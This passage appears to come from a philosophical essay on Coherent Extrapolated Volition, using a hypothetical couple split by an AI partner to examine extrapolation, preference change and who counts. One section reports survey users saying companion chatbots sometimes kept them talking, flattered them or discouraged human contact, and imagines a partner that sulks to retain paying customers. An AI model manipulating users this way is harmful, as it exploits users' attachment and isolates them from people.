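More knowledge would probably have less effect on Beth's love for Adam. She already knows his faults, though she might learn that he had been bored for years. Time is more likely to weaken her love. Yudkowsky describes the ideal extrapolation as giving someone new knowledge, having them think for a year, and seeing what their opinion would be after growing up for fifty years. By then Beth would probably have stopped missing Adam, but that would not mean she had been wrong to want him. Widows also recover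 from grief without concluding that it made no difference whether their husbands lived. An extrapolation that treated recovery as a change of mind would erase nearly every attachment to a particular person.

Yudkowsky expected love to do well under CEV because people's loving wishes can reinforce each other. He wrote that the hatred between Israelis and Palestinians cancels out, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add together like the photons in a laser. Beth's love is narrower. Her wish to have Adam home doesn't conflict with another woman's wish to have her own husband home, but the two wishes reinforce each other only if both women want the same general rule about what suppliers may offer.

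If they knew more, Carl and Dora might care more about their trio, and other people might care more about clubs and gatherings, because they would see losses they now overlook. Extrapolation could also create new wishes. The woman who would have met Adam after an ordinary divorce doesn't know he exists. If she knew everything, she might wish she had met him, but she would also know about hundreds of other men she had narrowly missed, so losing the chance to meet one of them would probably matter little to her.

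If these guesses are right, extrapolation would remove much of what Dworkin and Harsanyi wanted to exclude, without a rule against it, and Beth and Adam's friends would keep most of their case. But they are only guesses, and Yudkowsky thought arguing about what CEV would decide was enjoyable but useless, so he required members of a mailing list to donate $10 to his institute for 48 hours of it.

### If Adam felt what Beth feels

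Adam knows that Beth is unhappy, but he does not feel her grief. If "knew more" includes feeling it as she does, then to be fair, the AI would also have to let Beth feel how restless Adam was at home and how content he is now. Each might then want what the other wanted at the start.

If Adam's extrapolated volition were to stay, it would agree with Beth's, but he would still have decided to leave. What the AI may do then depends partly on the distance, in Yudkowsky's term, between Adam and his volition. The distance is short if Adam would readily agree with his volition once someone explained it, and medium if he would need extended education and argument before it seemed obvious. If one evening of honest talk with Beth would change his mind, the AI could reasonably suggest that before supplying the artificial partner. If he would need ten years of moral growth, he would experience a refusal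 as somebody else's will.

He might also still want to leave, but more kindly. He could tell Beth in person, give her time, and keep playing with Carl and Dora. This seems the most likely result for a decent man, and he would give up fairly little.

The Elon University survey (Rainie and Husser) offers some indirect evidence, since a majority of the companion users it surveyed expected AI to increase isolation and loneliness but used it anyway. However, a prediction about society is not much like a wife's grief, and few of these users were leaving anyone. Many were not strongly attached either, since 36% said they would not miss talking to AI about personal matters at all, and only 24% would miss it a lot.

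Suppose Adam felt all of Beth's grief and still wanted to leave. Beth could no longer complain that he didn't understand what he was doing, but her wish would still count under CEV, because CEV extrapolates her volition as well as his.

Simply adding up gains and losses could then penalise Adam for his sympathy. Suppose he gains 10 by leaving and Beth loses 8, for a total of +2. If extrapolation makes him feel half of her loss, his gain falls to 6 and the total to −2, although he still wants to go. He could have left if he were callous, but his sympathy makes the sum count half of Beth's loss twice. Harsanyi's later exclusion of benevolent preferences would prevent this double counting.

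### Growing up farther together

Under CEV, the AI has to work out what people would wish if they "had grown up farther together", and that phrase may favour human company even before Adam's own wishes are considered. Yudkowsky included it because people do in fact interact, so a model of them should include their interactions, and because the social forces that help make people nice should influence the result. He added that CEV might exclude some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television show.

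One can argue that this is a bias, because an Adam who had grown up farther together with others would have spent many more years among people. He would have old friends, and he might have learned to be patient with Beth. Those years would shape his answer if we asked whether he wanted to give all that up, a little as fifty years in a monastery would shape a monk's answer if we asked whether he would rather have married.

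People's views on AI romance seem to be related to the families they grew up in. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Young Adults From Intact Families Are Less Comfortable With AI Relationships*, 75% of unpartnered young adults whose parents were married when the respondents were 16 were uncomfortable with or opposed to AI romance, compared with 66% of the others. About the same share of each group was open to it, and the groups differed mainly in how many were unsure. Families with married parents also differ from other families in other ways, so this is weak evidence that upbringing causes the difference.

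The phrase can be defended as accurate because an Adam modelled without human company would be damaged, like the neglected children in Brownlee's argument, rather than unbiased. Growing up together also need not make people fond of one another. Some people who have known each other for decades decide to live apart. If Adam had experienced human company at its best and still preferred a machine, his choice would be better informed than it is now.

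Both cases have some force, but Yudkowsky's two reasons support different models once good artificial partners exist. If the aim is realism, the model should include Adam's artificial partner, because he would really spend the coming years with it. If the aim is to make people nicer, the model might leave the artificial partner out, as it might leave out bad television. But then somebody has to judge that the artificial partner's influence is bad, which is part of what Beth needs to show.

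The AI could extrapolate Adam both with and without the artificial partner. Yudkowsky spoke of "figuring it both ways" in uncertain cases and leaving options open where the results do not converge. If Adam would want the same thing either way, it doesn't matter which extrapolation the AI uses. If he would stay only after growing up without the artificial partner, the AI should not claim that he really wants to stay.

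### Wants that change before anyone asks

Suppose a third of adults have retreated by the time anyone runs CEV. Yudkowsky wrote that extrapolation has to start from a person's current self, and retreat would have changed the selves it starts from. After ten years with a partner that never tires of him, Adam may have no friends and little patience for human beings. Beth may have an artificial partner of her own and no longer want him back. The AI could find that hardly anyone objected to retreat, largely because retreat had already changed the people who would have objected.

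Running CEV earlier would not be neutral either. In an April 2026 YouGov poll, 81% of adults said that no close friend, acquaintance or family member of theirs had had a romance with a chatbot. Most people are therefore judging something they have barely seen. Extrapolation is supposed to supply the missing knowledge, but people may need to live with an artificial partner to know what it is like, and doing so may change what they want.

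To judge which of two pleasures is better, Mill's *Utilitarianism* suggests asking people who have experienced both. By that test Adam is a good judge, since he has lived with both Beth and the artificial partner, and he prefers the artificial partner. But Mill also compared the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that dies easily without nourishment. If he was right, Adam may be a better judge after one year of retreat than after ten.

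Suppliers of AI partners have an interest in how people's wants change. In *AI romantic partners will harm society*, Leventov gave a personal estimate of about 75% that rapid, unregulated growth of AI partners would be a "huge blow to society". Some users notice some of the pressure he worried about. In Rainie and Husser, 27% of companion users said their chatbot at times wanted to keep them talking, 35% said it at times agreed with them too much, and 6% said it at times discouraged them from talking with other people.

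The green-shoes test can expose some manufactured wants. If Adam learned that his artificial partner sulked whenever he mentioned Beth because sulking kept customers paying, he might well disown his wish to leave. If he learned only that its makers had worked hard to make it funny, he probably wouldn't mind. A want that other people helped shape can still be a person's own, as Beth's wish for a lifelong marriage is.

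The test fails if the supplier has also changed the standards Adam would use to judge the printout. Over several years, the partner might persuade him that sulking is a sign of love. New facts can correct a false belief, but it is less clear how they could undo a change in taste.

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to give people no motive to fight over the AI's initial design, and counting everyone helps with that. But people would still have a motive to influence one another's wishes beforehand. A company that expected someone to run CEV in ten years could try to sell as many artificial partners as possible before then, and its opponents could campaign against them. A partial safeguard would be to record what people want now and let the AI consult the record later, much as doctors consult what a patient said before becoming confused, though Adam would reasonably object to that comparison.

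### Children who have no vote

CEV extrapolates only people who are alive, so it leaves out the children Adam and Beth would have had. Arbital defends this choice mainly by arguing against adding animals and the dead. The living are a simple group for people to agree on, and they can protest or withdraw their support if the AI's makers leave them out. If it is right to care about anyone else, that concern can come from the extrapolated volitions of the living, whereas including others from the start might make a mistake permanent. In 2004 Yudkowsky likewise left it to the majority to decide whether to include chimpanzees.

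The same reasons apply to children who are never born. But Arbital also includes infants and uncontacted tribes, though they are powerless, partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes. Whether Adam and Beth's children will be present depends on the AI. If it helps Adam leave, they will never exist, so they could not object to being left out.

A reader commenting on the Arbital page disputes that the living are such an obvious choice. The reader imagines Carol, who is rich and wants to weight people by their present influence; Dennis, who wants to include every human who has ever lived; and Evelyn, who has many children and wants to give weight to the people who would have existed in future generations. Each can argue for their own proposal, so it may be harder to agree on the living than Arbital suggests.

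Births would still matter under CEV, but only as far as living people cared about them. Beth wants children, and her parents want grandchildren. Arbital's reassurance to animal-rights activists is that a small group with strong feelings could protect animals, because most people would gain little from hurting them. People who want more births can't rely on the same argument, because Adam and others like him gain a great deal from retreat. Extrapolating only living people settles part of the question in advance, because a fall in births, however large, then counts against retreat only if somebody already alive minds it or suffers from it.

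Including possible children would settle the question the other way. Adam and Beth alone could have had an enormous number of different children. If each had a vote and wanted to be born, they would outvote everyone alive. The AI could instead include only the children who would have been born without artificial partners, but that would make a world without artificial partners the standard for judging retreat. Counting only the living is less arbitrary, as long as they remember that this choice is not neutral.

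Delaying CEV would change who is alive as well as what people want. If it ran thirty years after artificial partners became common, people who retreated to them would have had fewer children than they otherwise would, while the children of people who stayed in human company would have grown up. If parents pass on some of their taste for human company, the population could gradually become less drawn to artificial partners, even as suppliers tried to make these partners more attractive. It is impossible to say now which influence would be stronger.
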